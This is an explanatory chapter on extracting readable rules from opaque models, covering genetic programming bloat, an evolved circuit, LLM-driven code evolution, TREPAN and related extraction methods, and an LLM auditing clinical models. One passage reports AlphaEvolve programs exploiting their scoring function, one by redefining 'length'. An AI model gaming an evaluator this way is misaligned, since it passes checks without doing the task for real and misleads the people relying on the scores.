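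## Judging a model produced by a genetic algorithm

Converting a neural network or a forest into rules depends on knowing how such models are built, and "produced by a genetic algorithm" describes only how someone found the model. A genetic algorithm can search through anything that a computer can vary and score. If the candidates are lists of network weights, the result is a neural network, and an auditor can convert it like any other. If they are sets of if-then rules, the result is already a set of rules, even though Bostrom and Yudkowsky class models produced by genetic algorithms with neural networks as nearly impossible to understand. An auditor should therefore ask the bank what its algorithm varied. The search can still affect the result, as one generation of genetic programming shows.

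### One generation, step by step

Suppose a bank wants a program that approves or refuses applicants based on whether they are new to the bank (N), have a documented salary (S) and have a good repayment record (R). The bank approves new customers with a documented salary and existing customers with a good record, and refuses everyone else. There are eight possible combinations of N, S and R, so a program's fitness can be the number of combinations it decides correctly.

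1. **Create programs at random.** Here there are four, built from "and", "or" and "not".
2. **Score them.** The table gives the results.
3. **Choose parents.** The algorithm draws two programs at random, keeps the better one, and does the same again for the second parent.
4. **Cross them.** It cuts a random branch from one parent and puts a random branch of the other in its place.
5. **Mutate some of the children.** It replaces a random part with a new one.
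6. **Repeat** steps 3 to 5 until there are four children, which replace their parents.

| Program | Correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| (N and S) or (R and S) | 7 |
| (R and not N) or (R and N) | 6 |
| S or R | 6 |
| N | 4 |

If the top two programs become parents, crossover can replace "R and S" in the first with "R and not N" from the second. The child, "(N and S) or (R and not N)", classifies all eight cases correctly. It is also easy to read, since each half is one approval rule.

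Some programs contain redundant parts. The second one in the table is a longer way of writing "R". A mutation could turn the first into "(N and S) or (R and R)", which repeats R unnecessarily but still scores 7. The score counts only correct decisions, so redundancy doesn't lower it.

### How useless code builds up

Over many generations, such detours can make up nearly the whole program. This problem is called bloat, and *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives its usual definition as growth in program size without a significant return in fitness.

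*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations for why evolved programs grow long. One is that there are far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped improving tends to drift towards long ones. Another is that useless code protects the useful part. The correct loan program has eight nodes (operations and inputs), and a random cut always hits one of them. If a second program has the same eight nodes plus 92 that cannot affect the output, only 8 percent of cuts hit working code. Its children are more likely to remain correct, so long programs spread even though their decisions are no better.

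*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) measured how programs grew on a larger version of the loan problem, in which two yes-or-no inputs select which of four others to copy to the output. Langdon kept 500 programs and scored them on all 64 possible combinations of inputs. In a typical run, every program was correct by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected the output. In longer runs with 50 programs and no size limit, the largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes.

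The growth eventually stopped. Once programs are so large that crossover rarely damages the working part, nearly all of them have the same score, and their size drifts up and down at random. At the end of Langdon's longest runs, the average tree was at most 6 percent of the size of the largest tree that had appeared.

An evolved program's stored size is therefore a poor measure of its opacity. The program with 15,495 instructions is correct on every possible input, so four approval rules with three conditions each describe it completely. Those rules are easy to find only because the task is known and has 64 cases. Finding rules for an evolved credit model with twenty numerical inputs would be harder, because the correct rules are unknown and there are too many possible inputs to check.

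Software can remove much of the useless code. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method records the output of every branch of a program on the training data. If two branches always give the same output, it replaces the larger with the smaller, so x + x + x becomes 3 × x if 3 × x already occurs elsewhere in the program. On five data sets, this made the average program two to three times smaller. Allowing small differences in output made programs 10 to 20 times smaller, but the best programs then lost accuracy, and in one example the approximate versions shrank to a single node. Even the exact method compares branches only on the training records, so two branches that agree on all of those may disagree for an unusual applicant, as with the empty branches that Vidal and colleagues pruned from their trees.

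The working part of a program can be very short. *Galop* (2026), which presents a system for running genetic programming on a graphics chip, reports average working lengths of 3.6 to 14.7 instructions after 100 generations, depending on the task. Mitchell remarks that extracting the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible, but the extraction can be automated.

### A circuit that used its surroundings

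Evolved solutions can also work in ways that nobody intended. Thompson reported the best-known case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each cell on the chip can perform a small logical operation and connect to its four neighbours. He used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

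The algorithm kept 50 strings of 1,800 bits and tested each on the real chip, not in a simulation. A test consisted of ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order. Fitness was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. For each new generation, the algorithm carried over the best string unchanged and bred 49 others.

The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and its cells react within nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds for one tone and 1 millisecond for the other. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit produced a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

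To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced its connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then tried holding cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 percent.

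Later experiments revealed more of the mechanism. Two of the circuit's three parts turn a brief oscillation in the third into a steady output, and the unconnected cells affect the timing of nearby signals. All measurable activity in the circuit stops while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the circuit gives the right output for how long the input was high. The researchers could not find what stores this information, though they suspected a slow build-up of charge somewhere on the chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked. The researchers did establish that the circuit resets during every cycle of the input, which makes faults that appear only after long use unlikely.

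The circuit's behavior is much easier to state than its mechanism. At about 31°C, its output is high for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and low for those below 1.6 kHz, and it flickers in between. But nobody could derive this rule from the 1,800 bits alone, because the circuit's behavior also depends on the temperature and the particular piece of silicon. This is an extreme case of what Creel calls a lack of run transparency.

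An evolved credit program is unlikely to depend on quirks of the computer it evolved on, because ordinary software is designed to behave the same on any working computer. It can still exploit chance patterns in its training data or flaws in its scoring function, but an auditor can inspect both the data and the function.

### Evolving rules and short formulas

Learning classifier systems evolve if-then rules directly. In some of them, each candidate is a complete rule set, so an auditor can read the best one like any other rule set. In others, each candidate is a single rule and the whole population makes the decisions. If hundreds of overlapping rules vote, the model is as hard to read as a forest of decision trees.

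Symbolic regression evolves formulas that predict a number. Comparing a formula's result with a cutoff turns the formula into an if-then rule, but the rule is only as readable as the formula. Many systems therefore subtract a penalty for length from the fitness score. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a second reason for keeping formulas short. A larger size limit lets the search choose from more formulas, which increases the risk of finding one that fits only the training data.

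Too large a penalty on size can make the search favour a flawed program over a correct but bloated one. Suppose that in the loan example the penalty is 0.01 points per node. The correct program with eight nodes scores 7.92, its bloated version with 100 nodes scores 7.00, and the program with seven nodes and one wrong decision scores 6.93. If the penalty is 0.02 points per node, the bloated program scores 6.00 and the flawed one 6.86, so a search that has not yet found the short correct program would favour the flawed one. *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that strict size control can discard useful pieces too early. A gentler option is to use size only to break ties in fitness. Another is to evolve programs of fixed length, which *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) says helps to control bloat.

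A longer formula can be clearer than a shorter one. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (2025) describes a method that evolves rules for scheduling appointments and repairs formulas whose units do not match, such as one that adds minutes to a number of patients. The repairs improved performance but made the programs somewhat larger than those from standard genetic programming. A manager may well prefer a longer formula if every step in it has a meaning.

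### Code that a language model changes

Random changes to code usually break it, so in newer systems a language model proposes the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's version in *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025). According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, a language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

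Open-source systems soon followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In 2026, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* applied the approach to encryption code for Google's chips.

These programs grow much less than Langdon's. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of four systems, with 100 rounds of changes in each. On mathematical tasks, the best program typically had a third more lines than the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, where the starting programs were already large, the length hardly changed.

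The most common edit was adjusting numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard optimizer tune only their numbers. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the run's final program. Much of the late progress was therefore tuning, so a reader can see the numbers but is given no reason for them.

### Whether readable code is enough

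Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested how well people can understand such code, using programs from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system of this kind. The programs try to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, choosing a bin for each item as it arrives. Each program scores every bin and puts the item in the one with the highest score.

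The program called c12 is a list of 11 if-then branches. It was evolved for bins with a capacity of 150 and items of sizes 20 to 100. The score depends only on how much space the bin would have left:

- If 7 or less would be left, the score is from 1 to 4, with tighter fits scoring at least as high as looser ones.
- If more than 7 but no more than 21 would be left, the score is between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on which of six branches applies.
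- If more than 21 would be left, the score is 0.99.

An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the program never picks a bin from the middle group, and one branch could replace the six for that group. In effect, the program looks for a tight fit and otherwise takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units of space left. Herrmann and Pallez suggest that this works because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with less space than that can't take another item, so it is better to avoid leaving a bin in that state with much space wasted.

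Another program, c14, has only a few lines but is much harder to explain. For an item of size s and a bin with capacity c and remaining space b, it starts with this score:

(b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

c14 then reverses the sign of a bin's score unless the item fills that bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this last step, but they needed several sets of experiments to find out what the program did. Anyone with a calculator can work through c14 for one item, so it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but reading the code does not show which kinds of bin it tends to choose.

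Herrmann and Pallez conclude that these programs are largely opaque even to experts. That is fair for c14 but too harsh for c12 if the aim is only to state what the program does. Herrmann and Pallez also want to know why a method works and whether the idea applies to other problems, which is more than an auditor needs. They then wrote a simpler method with two parameters that outperformed the evolved programs.

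People examine larger programs less closely. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The programs often had over 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians mostly judged them by their scores, their outputs and pictures of those outputs. Some programs exploited the scoring function. One did this by defining a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length", and although the code was readable, a person still had to notice the trick.

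### Evolving an explanation

A genetic algorithm can also search for rules that explain another model. G-REX does this by evolving rules and favoring those that are short and closely match the model's outputs. It needs only those outputs, so the opaque model can be a network, a forest or another evolved program. The rules can take any form that the algorithm can vary, including M-of-N conditions.

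A simple fitness function of this kind is

fitness = number of cases where the rules match the model − w × number of conditions

where w is the price of a condition. Suppose one set of rules matches the bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants with five conditions, and another matches it on 962 with 20. If w is 1, the shorter set wins by 945 to 942. If w is 0.5, the longer one wins by 952 to 947.5. The person who sets w thus decides how much fidelity a shorter explanation is worth.

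A genetic algorithm can also reduce an ensemble to one tree, as in a 2017 method by Vandewiele and colleagues. Vidal and colleagues point out that this method, unlike their own exact one, does not guarantee that the tree makes the same decisions as the ensemble. A genetic search may also miss the best rules, and two runs may return different ones.

A genetic algorithm can show the bank's auditor a rule that affects few applicants, which a method that requires every leaf to contain a tenth of the records may exclude. Suppose an address rule changes the result for 33 of 1,000 applicants and takes two conditions to state. If the fitness function subtracts a penalty of w for each condition, adding the rule to the explanation gains 33 matches and subtracts 2 × w, so it raises the fitness whenever w is below 16.5. The algorithm still has to find the rule during its search.

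## Fitting approximate rules by querying the model

G-REX is one of many methods that need only a model's outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call these methods pedagogical, and call methods that use a network's weights decompositional. Pedagogical methods suit an auditor who can run the bank's model but not inspect it. The auditor can also decide how long the rules may be, since their length need not grow with the model's size. But the rules only approximate the model, and someone has to choose the inputs on which they should match it closely.

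### Four steps and the choices in them

The general procedure is short:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the model on each input and record the output.
3. Fit rules to the recorded outputs, not to the true answers.
4. Stop when the rules reach a size limit or match the model closely enough.

A model's outputs are easier to collect than real outcomes. A bank can get its model's decision on a loan applicant by running the model, but it has to lend the money and wait to learn whether the applicant repays. The auditor can also record the model's score instead of its decision, which separates applicants who barely passed from those who passed easily.

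Being able to query the model helps most when the rules form a tree. An ordinary tree-learning program has a fixed set of records, and every test divides them further. If each test halves them, 1,000 records leave about 31 at a node after five tests and about one after ten, so the program has almost no evidence for choosing its deepest tests. A program that can query a model can generate as many new applicants for that node as it needs and use the model's outputs to label them.

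Choosing the inputs is harder, because it determines which applicants the rules will describe well. The auditor can start with the training records but will usually need more cases. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, suggests using real cases whose true answers are unknown, such as DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterized. Without such cases, the auditor has to invent applicants. The auditor can draw each attribute uniformly between its lowest and highest values, but this gives equal weight to all combinations, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Alternatively, the auditor can draw from a statistical model of real applicants, so that the rules are most faithful to the network for common types of applicant. Craven prefers this second method because a short tree often cannot match a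 network everywhere.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), presented a program called TREPAN, which imitates a neural network with a decision tree:

1. Run the network on all training records and replace the true answers with the network's outputs.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a further test could raise the tree's fidelity most.
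4. Take the training records that reach this leaf. If there are fewer than 1,000, generate new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the leaf, and label them with the network.
5. Find the test that best separates the different outputs, and split the leaf in two.
6. Close a new leaf if nearly all inputs that reach it get the same output.
7. Repeat from step 3 until every leaf is closed or the tree reaches its size limit.

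To pick a leaf n, TREPAN calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that end at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that end at the leaf and on which the two disagree. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs with 95 percent fidelity scores 0.02. One that receives 10 percent with 70 percent fidelity scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. If the bank's address rule changes the result for one applicant in thirty, a leaf whose only errors come from that rule scores at most 0.033. TREPAN splits every leaf with a higher score first, and it may reach the size limit before it splits this one.

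The tests can be M-of-N conditions. TREPAN begins with the single condition that best separates the outputs, say "missed payment". It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It might move to "both missed payment and returned cheque", then to "at least two of missed payment, returned cheque and court judgment".

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each value separately, subject to the conditions on the path. It draws categories according to their frequencies in the training records, and numbers from a smoothed version of the recorded values. An M-of-N condition complicates this, because TREPAN must first choose which of the listed tests to satisfy. Craven works through a case with two inputs, x1 between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no x2, where all values are equally likely. The path requires x1 > 0.4 and at least one of "x1 < 0.6" and "x2 is yes".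 Once x1 is above 0.4, these two tests have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN therefore enforces the first in two-fifths of cases and the second in three-fifths, without enforcing the other. The generated inputs do not quite follow the joint distribution given the conditions, although Craven says they do. In this case, x2 is "yes" for 80 percent of them, and the correct share is 75 percent.

If two M-of-N conditions on a path shared an input, finding values that satisfy both might be a hard search problem. TREPAN avoids this by using each input in at most one M-of-N condition per path.

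TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when at least 95 percent of the inputs there get the same output, at a 95 percent confidence level. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs are enough if they all get the same output. A rule that affects one in thirty of a leaf's applicants falls within the 5 percent tolerance, so TREPAN may stop splitting the leaf without finding that rule.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with either no hidden layer or one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 records), recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene (468), recognize the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000), and predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435). They limited TREPAN's trees to 15 internal nodes. For comparison, they fitted trees to the true answers with C4.5, a standard program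 that tests one input at a time.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
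| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

Each node in a C4.5 tree tests one condition, so the tree has as many conditions as nodes. TREPAN's trees predicted the true classes more accurately than C4.5's on all four data sets. They always had fewer nodes than C4.5's trees, but only the protein-coding tree had clearly fewer conditions, and the promoter tree had twice as many. Fidelity to the network was also lowest on the promoter data. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of their 57 inputs, which a small tree cannot do.

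### What the generated inputs contribute

Craven's thesis tests which parts of TREPAN matter by removing them one at a time. It also adds two data sets, one on the pronunciation of English words and one on faults in telephone lines. For the telephone faults, the model was an ensemble of 20 networks with more than 10,000 weights and constants in total.

Without generated inputs, TREPAN had only the training records, labelled with the network's outputs. Its trees' fidelity to the network fell for heart disease, pronunciation and promoters, but hardly changed for voting or for protein coding, where generated inputs probably added little to the 20,000 records. When TREPAN drew inputs uniformly instead of imitating the real data, fidelity fell for heart disease, pronunciation and especially telephone faults, because the program used its tests on regions that contain hardly any real cases.

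On the telephone data, generated inputs lowered TREPAN's fidelity from over 95 percent to 89.3 percent. Many of the measurements on a telephone line depend on one another, but TREPAN draws each separately, so it generated combinations that real lines do not produce. Income, age, job and address are also related in loan applications, so an auditor who shuffles them independently may get a tree that describes how the bank's model treats unrealistic applicants.

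Estimating the distributions afresh at each node made almost no difference, and splitting the worst leaf first gave about the same fidelity as growing the tree one level at a time. The advantage of splitting the worst leaf first is that the auditor can stop growing the tree at any number of nodes.

Adding nodes to the extracted tree does not always improve fidelity much. For a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, the tree's first test brought fidelity close to 80 percent, and later tests barely raised it. Craven attributes this to the network's predictions clustering around zero, where tiny differences decided whether it predicted "up" or "down". Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, including those with little practical effect, and trading on the final tree's predictions earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's.

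### Sampling inside each branch

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improved the generated inputs by drawing them from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training records. Each component describes one cluster of applicants, with its own typical income, debt and age. Inputs vary independently within a cluster, but the mixture can still reflect that high earners tend to be older.

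Suppose 70 percent of applicants belong to a young cluster and 30 percent to an older one, and a node requires an income above 40,000. If 5 percent of the young cluster and 60 percent of the older one earn that much, then 3.5 percent of all applicants are young and reach the node, and 18 percent are older and reach it. The method therefore draws 16 percent of the node's new applicants from the young cluster and 84 percent from the older one. It draws their incomes only from the part of each cluster's income curve above 40,000, so every generated applicant reaches the node. Breiman and Shang's born-again method instead draws from the whole population and discards applicants who do not reach the node. If only one applicant in 1,000 reaches it, the method discards 999 of every 1,000 draws.

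These trees matched the model more closely than CART, another standard tree program, in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.957 to CART's 0.945 for a breast cancer forest, and 0.900 to CART's 0.818 for a prostate cancer forest. They were also more stable than born-again trees. With 20,000 generated inputs per node, two trees extracted from the same diabetes model had the same test at 67 percent of their nodes on average, compared with 25 percent for born-again trees, so two auditors using the more stable method would still get different tests at about a third of the nodes.

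Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of generated inputs grows, the tree approaches the one that the same greedy algorithm would build with unlimited queries. More queries therefore reduce the sampling error but don't fix the weakness of greedy growth. For example, a model might approve when exactly one of two answers is "yes", with all four combinations equally likely. Neither answer alone helps predict the decision, so even with unlimited queries the greedy algorithm stops at a single leaf with 50 percent fidelity, although a tree with four leaves would match the model exactly.

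*Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter paper by the same researchers (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), fits such trees to a controller that balances a pole on a cart. A tree with seven nodes reduces to one rule: push right if the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071, and otherwise push left. Used as a controller, this rule scored 152 points, compared with 190 for a tree with 31 nodes and 200 for the original controller.

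The researchers also trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months, and deliberately left in the time until recurrence, an input that reveals the answer. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and was at the top of six.

Their test with gender is closer to the mortgage case. They trained ten forests to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender among the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, always at the fourth or fifth level. In those seven forests, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.49 points. In the other three, the difference still averaged 0.25 points. An input's presence in the tree gives an auditor reason to investigate, but its absence does not show that the model ignores that input.

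### Soft trees

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) changes the tree instead of the inputs. Each internal node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every possible output. A small change in a weight changes the result only slightly, so training can adjust all the nodes together, as in a network, instead of choosing tests one by one. The finished tree takes its prediction from the leaf at the end of the most probable path.

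Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree of depth 8 to classify images of handwritten digits. It was 94.45 percent accurate when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 percent accurate when trained on a mix of the true labels and the predictions of a network that was 99.21 percent accurate. The tree trained on the mix must therefore have agreed with the network on between 96.0 and 97.6 percent of images. On a set of measurements of printed letters, the tree was 81.0 percent accurate and its teacher, an ensemble of networks, was 95.9 percent accurate, so the two agreed on at most 85.1 percent of cases.

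Frosst and Hinton want the tree to replace the network, and training on true labels helps with that. An auditor should leave the true labels out, because training on them makes the tree less faithful to the network on inputs the network gets wrong.

The conditions in a soft tree are also long. Each node has one weight per pixel, so for a digit image of 784 pixels, the eight nodes on one path contain 6,272 weights. The weights at some nodes make sense when displayed as a picture. For example, one node separates threes from eights by responding to ink at the two places where a 3 would have to close to become an 8. Weights for a loan application can't be interpreted this way because they do not form a picture.

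### Rules for the neighbourhood of one case

A refused applicant may only want an explanation of one decision. Local surrogates provide this by approximating the model near a single input. The standard method, LIME, randomly changes the applicant's details to create a few hundred or a few thousand variants and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The simple model is often a weighted sum, but it can be a small decision tree, in which case the applicant's path through the tree is an if-then rule.

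One might expect any model to look simple from close up. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured how well local surrogates fit, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and their average)

A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. For networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets, weighted sums scored between 0.24 and 0.89, and ordinary trees between 0.40 and 0.89. Trees did better on six data sets and clearly worse on the other two.

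Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then added hidden layers to the network, and the fidelity of both kinds of surrogate fell. With three or more layers, the weighted sums often scored below 0.2, and the trees levelled off or declined after two or three. In the main experiments, though, no weighted sum scored that low. Fidelity probably fell because a deeper network can have more on-off patterns in the same neighbourhood, each with its own linear formula. The surrogate they proposed, a tree with soft splits, kept a higher score, but its conditions are harder to read.

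If a ReLU network's weights are available, an auditor can avoid this problem by using the exact rule for the applicant's activation pattern. An auditor who can only run the model has to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be, and so must again decide where the inputs come from.

### A language model as the auditor

In all these methods, a fixed program chooses the queries. In November 2026, Liu and Yang, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, left the choice to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients and trained models to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about each patient: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they trained four kinds of model:

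- a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, here with curves for the continuous inputs
- an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs
- an ensemble of boosted trees
- a neural network with one or two hidden layers

They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 32 models in total. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular stroke syndrome. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third added a sudden step in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds, the scale on which the models add up risk, by one unit. A drop of one unit turns a risk of 50 percent into 27 percent.

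GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write and run code to get the audited model's predictions for any inputs, but could not see the model's weights or the patients' records. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. It then had to submit a formula that imitated the model, a list of problems, and a list of relationships that a doctor would not expect. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules in advance, and a program applied them.

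The formulas matched the models' log-odds on later patients with a mean R² of 0.976. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a standard 42-term formula to each model, as a human analyst might, and these averaged 0.959.

| Kind of model | Mean R², GPT-6 Astra | Mean R², analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
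| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |

The networks were the hardest models to describe, though Liu and Yang had expected the boosted trees to be. Access to the weights of two networks raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

#### Formulas instead of rules

GPT-6 Astra's formulas are not if-then rules, and they are long, with a median of 128 terms. Some terms are a weight times an input, and others are hinges, such as 0.03 × max(0, age − 70), which is zero up to age 70 and then rises steadily. A median of 25.5 terms are products of two inputs. Adding a cutoff turns a formula of median length into a single rule, "high risk if the total is above zero", but that total is a sum of 128 terms. Age may appear in a dozen of them, including products with other inputs, so the effect of being older depends on the patient's other details.

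Converting the formula into rules with simpler conditions makes it much longer. A hinge is a ReLU with one input, so it turns on or off when that input crosses a threshold. If a formula had 25 hinges for each of age, blood pressure and delay, the hinges would divide these three inputs into 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 boxes, and each box would need its own formula. The study therefore shows that a language model can write down a close imitation of an opaque model, but not whether it could do so as a list of rules that a person can read. Liu and Yang accept that a doctor could not take in these formulas at a glance and that shorter ones would be less faithful.

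A high R² also doesn't guarantee high fidelity, in the sense of making the same decisions as the model. R² measures how close the scores are, and a small error can still move a patient across a cutoff. A formula can also miss a rare rule and still have a high R². Suppose the scores in the bank's model have a variance of 2, and the address rule lowers the score by 1 for one applicant in thirty. A formula that omitted this rule but was otherwise perfect would have an R² of about 0.98, higher than GPT-6 Astra's average.

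#### Planted flaws and other reports

The list of problems did better at exposing hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and put it first on the list in 68 of them. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the program a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. Whether it would notice a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned is unknown.

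GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60 percent failed because the problem did not appear in the model's average behaviour or was below a minimum size. Most of the failures were real but small steps, and some were effects that held only for certain patients. The program could not find the remaining 164, or 15 percent of all checkable reports, in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in models without a planted flaw than in those with one, an average of 17 per audit compared with 10. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of these clean models.

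The unexpected relationships were even less reliable. Of 601 that GPT-6 Astra found in the clean models, 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A faithful description of a model includes the noise the model has learned. This is a drawback for a doctor who hopes to learn about strokes, but the bank's auditor wants the noise included because it affects applicants too.

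Each reported problem is a statement about the model's outputs, so software can test it by rerunning the model, without patient records. Liu and Yang recommend doing this before a person reads the list.

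## Checking the rules, and when to train a transparent model instead

Rerunning the model can test a whole set of rules as well as a single reported problem. The quickest checks come first, because rules that fail them need no further testing.

### Comparing the rules with a constant answer

If the bank's model refuses 90 percent of applicants, the rule "always refuse" has 90 percent fidelity. A fidelity figure therefore means little until the auditor compares it with that of a constant answer. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

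kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rules and the model would agree if each kept its own share of refusals but assigned them at random. For the rule "always refuse", chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 90 percent, so kappa is zero. If a small tree also refuses 90 percent of applicants but agrees with the model on 95 percent, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.13 / 0.18 = 0.72. Fidelity for each output is also worth reporting, because this tree matches 97 percent of the model's refusals but only 75 percent of its approvals.

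The auditor should also count the inputs that no rule covers. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) reports that existing algorithms often produce rule sets that are very accurate but may cover less than 10 percent of cases. If a rule set covers 100 of 1,000 applicants and matches the model on 98 of them, its fidelity on the covered applicants is 98 percent, but it leaves the model's decisions on the other 900 unexplained.

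### Testing on fresh inputs

Rules can fit the queries used to build them and fail on others, so the next check needs inputs that were not used to build the rules. If the rules disagreed with the model on 1 percent of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 random queries would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. An auditor who sees none can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the disagreement rate is below 1 percent. In general, if n random queries show no disagreement, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 queries. A single disagreement in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

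An auditor who changes the rules after finding a disagreement needs a new sample, because the old one was used to fit the new rules. The result also holds only for the distribution the queries were drawn from. Finding no disagreements on last year's applicants does not show that the rules match the model in a region where the bank has just started lending. Proving agreement on every possible input would remove this limit, but that is NP-hard even when comparing a single tree with a forest.

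Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, require this kind of testing to be ongoing. Their rules must match the model on every recorded observation, and when a new observation doesn't fit, an algorithm revises the rules until they match again. The rules aren't guaranteed to match the model on untested inputs.

### Rare groups, unusual inputs and refitting

A random sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose one applicant in thirty comes from a listed postal district, and the rules are wrong for a fifth of these people. The overall disagreement rate is 0.67 percent, so 300 random queries have a 13 percent chance of missing the error entirely. An auditor who draws all 300 queries from the listed districts will almost certainly find it. This check is worth running for each protected group, because other kinds of explanation can work less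 well for some groups than for others even when the model itself is fair, according to findings cited in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026).

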